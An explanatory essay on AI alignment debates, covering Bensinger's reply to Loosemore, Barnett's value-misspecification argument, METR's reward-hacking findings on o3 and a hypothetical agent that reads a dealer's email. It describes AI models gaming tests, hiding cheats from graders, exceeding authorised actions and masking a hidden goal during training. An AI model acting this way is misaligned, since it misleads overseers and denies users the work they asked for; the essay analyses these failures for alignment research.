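Loosemore had made the central argument in an earlier article, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered it in 2013. People remember his answer for the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care". Bensinger argued that an AI may understand exactly what its programmers meant and still produce a disaster because it has a different goal. It need not be stupid, weak or malicious.

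Some invented numbers show how this avoids Loosemore's contradiction:

| Plan | Pleasure produced | Chance that the programmers meant this |
|---|---|---|
| Put everyone on a drip | 100 | 0.1% |
| Help people live as they choose | 60 | 99% |

An AI that maximises pleasure chooses the drip, while one that tries to do what its programmers meant chooses the other plan, even though the two agree about every number in the table. When the programmers protest, the pleasure-maximiser can lower the 0.1% to zero and will still choose the drip, because it never uses that column to make its choice. It can do this without considering itself infallible, since it can still doubt its theory of what causes pleasure and correct the theory when somebody finds a mistake.

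People can also understand the process that made them without changing what they want. MIRI's technical agenda points out that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't come to find contraception abhorrent.

This also undermines Loosemore's hope that the AI would repair itself. An AI has a reason to change its design if the change serves the goal it already has. Changing itself to respect its programmers' intentions would lead to less pleasure, so the pleasure-maximiser has a reason not to do it.

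Bensinger argues that programmers can't rely on telling an AI at the start to adopt people's real intentions once it is clever enough to understand them. They have to install that instruction while the AI is too simple to grasp it, so they must use a stand-in for "real intentions" that the early system can work with. They can't ask the superintelligence for help with this, because it doesn't exist yet. If the stand-in is slightly wrong, the superintelligence that grows out of the early system may see the error and pursue the stand-in anyway.

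Loosemore's point about checking code is stronger than the rest of his argument. If programmers built an AI that had to consult them before acting, rewiring their brains first would break the rule, as long as the rule covered that kind of act. The hard part is getting such a rule into the machine in the form they intended. Bensinger showed that a machine could understand people and still ignore what they meant, but he didn't show how likely this is, and he was writing about an AI whose programmers give it an explicit goal in code. Language models, by contrast, acquire both their knowledge and their habits from training, and as neural networks they look more like Loosemore's swarm than like the logical machines he was criticizing.

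### Barnett's challenge

Some of the older warnings seem to describe systems that act on a bad description of what people want. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares wrote that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that this might fit human intentions poorly. In a 2017 talk, he described the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

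In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He argues that they described two difficult tasks: producing an explicit measure of how good an outcome is, about as accurate as an ordinary person's judgement, and making a powerful AI pursue that measure. He doesn't claim that the researchers expected AIs to be ignorant of human values, or that GPT-4 cares about maximising them.

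An AI that merely understood human values wouldn't accomplish the first task, because it might lie about them or stay silent. But GPT-4 usually gives a sensible answer when people ask it whether an outcome is good. It also tends to do what they mean, even when they word a request badly. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to use a model's answers to measure how good an outcome is, and he offered to bet on it.

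Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He wrote that the complexity of human wishes matters because all that detail has to get into the AI's preferences, which is a different and harder task than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need them, but something else prevents anyone from building it.

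A reply from the same side explained that the broom example was meant to show how hard it is to turn even a small task into something a machine can safely maximise, not that the broom would misunderstand the word "fill". Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. When it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, another bucket might make it 99.99% sure. The gain is tiny, but flooding the floor doesn't lower the score, so the broom keeps pouring.

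Barnett's supporters could say that a programmer now needs only a few lines of code that ask a language model what is good. One critic pointed out that a few lines of code could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers. Others found this comparison unfair, since a stranger on the telephone is slow and doesn't know the situation, while a language model could be part of the AI and have access to all the AI's information. That would make the advice much better, but something in the AI would still have to make it act on that advice.

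Barnett seems right that the warnings included the difficulty of specifying a goal, and that this difficulty has shrunk. Soares's words are hard to read any other way. But Yudkowsky's reply is a good argument against inferring that the rest will be easy.

### Can training teach wants as well as facts?

A model that can learn from examples what people want can perhaps also learn to want it, but Bensinger thinks the two differ in an important way, because "reality 'bites back'" when an AI has false beliefs. A model with a mistaken view of biochemistry makes bad predictions, and the flaw in its reasoning will probably cause errors in economics too. But a model can be excellent at biochemistry without caring about human welfare.

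Another commenter on Barnett's post objected that developers decide which errors training penalizes. If they devote half the training examples to good conduct, the commenter argued, training will penalize bad conduct as much as false beliefs.

Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose makers want it to produce as many diamonds as possible. Suppose training accidentally gives it the goal of calculating digits of pi, along with the belief that it will get to calculate more of them if it makes diamonds for now. It will behave exactly like an AI whose goal is to make diamonds, so training will not correct it. This is the same problem as with Nora and the cake, except that people are now trying to infer the AI's goal from behaviour that fits several explanations.

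The objector wasn't persuaded, because developers control all the feedback a model gets in training. That feedback becomes more detailed as the model improves, much as a robot learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk well. Developers could also avoid rewarding the kind of long-range planning that makes the story about pi possible. It is unclear how far they can avoid this while training agents to carry out long projects.

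A further argument in the thread concerns which goals training is likely to find. On one view, training favours the goal that takes the least information to specify, given what the model already knows. A model that understands the world better can specify human values more briefly, but it can specify other goals more briefly too. Suppose each extra bit of information makes a goal half as likely, and compare two goals:

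| Model | Bits to specify "do what people want" | Bits to specify "get a high score" | Odds in favour of "get a high score" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60 | 50 | 1,024 to 1 |
| Stronger | 30 | 20 | 1,024 to 1 |
| Stronger, with a smaller gap | 30 | 28 | 4 to 1 |

On these invented figures, halving the information needed to specify human values doesn't improve the odds if the information needed for the rival goal falls by the same amount. The odds depend on the difference between the two, and the argument includes no way to measure that difference for a real model.

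Some commenters doubted the distinction between predicting and preferring. They asked why we should say that GPT-4 only predicts what a helpful answer would look like when it carries out a request sensibly. Nobody has identified a separate part of the network that holds its wants. Vojta Kovarik, who broadly agrees with MIRI, granted that current models do care about people's preferences. He asked whether much more powerful AIs would do so without also caring about something else, in situations unlike their training, and under far more pressure to get results. He said he would be more hopeful if developers could make a model that resisted jailbreaks without extra filters.

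This version of the question is more useful than asking whether a model "really" cares, because researchers can test parts of it by looking for cases where doing what people mean and getting a high score require different actions.

### How often models do what people mean

Overly literal misreadings have become fairly rare in everyday use. A year after his post, Barnett restated his main point that language models usually carry out instructions as users intend, rather than following them literally to some disastrous extreme. For example, a chatbot asked to shorten a letter doesn't return an empty page.

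In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used people's demonstrations and ratings to train versions of GPT-3, an earlier language model, to follow instructions. Raters preferred the trained version's answers to those of the original model of the same size about 85% of the time. Developers had trained the original only to continue text, though that enormous body of text included many instructions and answers. So a system can learn a good deal about what people want before it reliably acts on it, and further training can narrow that gap.

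An AI that understands what is meant doesn't always act on it. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. When METR asked models to make a program run faster, they sometimes interfered with how the test measured time instead.

The models didn't seem confused about what their users wanted. METR asked OpenAI's o3 ten times whether this kind of conduct matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Because METR asked afterwards, the answers don't prove that o3 was considering the user's intention while it worked. They do show that it had the relevant knowledge, so misreading is an unlikely explanation.

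How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task, even though its understanding of what users want was the same. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research problems, where the model could often see how the test calculated its score, but in fewer than 1% of its runs on a larger and more varied set of tasks. METR could count only the cases it detected, so the true rates may have been higher.

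These figures support both sides to some extent. On most tasks o3 did no detectable cheating, which is a much better record than the story of the broom would suggest. But where cheating was easier, knowing what the user wanted often didn't prevent it. (Flattery has a similar cause, since it also earns high ratings.)

### Going past what anyone authorised

A system can do things people haven't authorised while pursuing the right aim. The agent that read the dealer's email was trying to get a good price for Fred's diamond, as Fred wanted. Greater ability makes such failures worse, because it gives the agent more ways to get what Fred wants that he would never have allowed. A weaker agent, unable to read the dealer's email, would have had to write to the dealer and ask.

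MIRI's technical agenda, in a passage that Barnett quotes, describes a more extreme hypothetical case. A superintelligent system designed to cure cancer does so by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Its makers may have meant it to cure cancer without doing anything bad, but the words "cure cancer" don't include that condition.

### What a better definition could fix

A better definition helps most with misreading. Fred could say that he wants the money this year, or he could rely on an AI that aims at what he means, which would work out the deadline itself or ask. Proposals for "do what I mean" recommend this aim, and companies' written rules for their models now partly require it.

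For an AI that reads a wish correctly and doesn't pursue it, a clearer request is unlikely to be enough. o3 could already tell METR what the user wanted. Developers have to change what training rewards, and here a better definition can help if it becomes part of the scoring. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 40% of the time and earns 1 point when it does. A cheat earns 1 point if the grader misses it and loses 1 point if the grader catches it. If the grader catches cheats with probability d, the average scores are:

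honest attempt: 0.4

cheat: (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d

Honesty pays better only if the grader catches more than 30% of cheats. On a harder task, where honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, the grader has to catch more than 45%. So unless graders improve along with the tasks, harder tasks give a model more reason to cheat. (The numbers are invented.)

Better graders can also lead a model to hide its cheating. Suppose an undetected cheat scores 1 and a detected one scores −1. If a grader catches half of the obvious cheats but only a fifth of the well-hidden ones, an obvious cheat scores 0 on average and a hidden one scores 0.6, so training would favour hiding. A commenter on Barnett's post suggested that language models have an advantage because they can do much of their reasoning in words that people can read. Investigators may therefore be able to see a cheat in the reasoning that they would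 miss in the result. A developer who punished every suspicious sentence might lose that advantage, because a model could learn to leave those sentences out.

Overstepping is partly a problem of definition too. Fred could forbid his agent to read other people's email, but it might then listen to the dealer's telephone calls, and he can't list everything he would object to. It is easier to say what the agent may do, for example that it may use only his own accounts and contact buyers openly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motivation to reject options for going rogue matters most for following instructions safely. That seems a smaller thing to instil than all human values. But an AI can understand a rule about permissions without obeying it, so developers also need to restrict what the agent is able to do.

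All this applies to both "do what I mean" and CEV. Each describes what an AI should aim at, but the description doesn't make a system pursue that aim. An AI could give an excellent account of humanity's extrapolated volition when asked without acting on it, as o3 did with the user's intention.

People would notice a false report more easily from a do-what-I-mean AI than from one pursuing CEV. Fred will discover the invented sale when the money doesn't arrive, and a programmer can run her program and see that it is no faster. Nobody could catch a false report of humanity's extrapolated volition in the same way, which is one more reason not to attempt CEV until people have established that an AI pursues wishes they can check.
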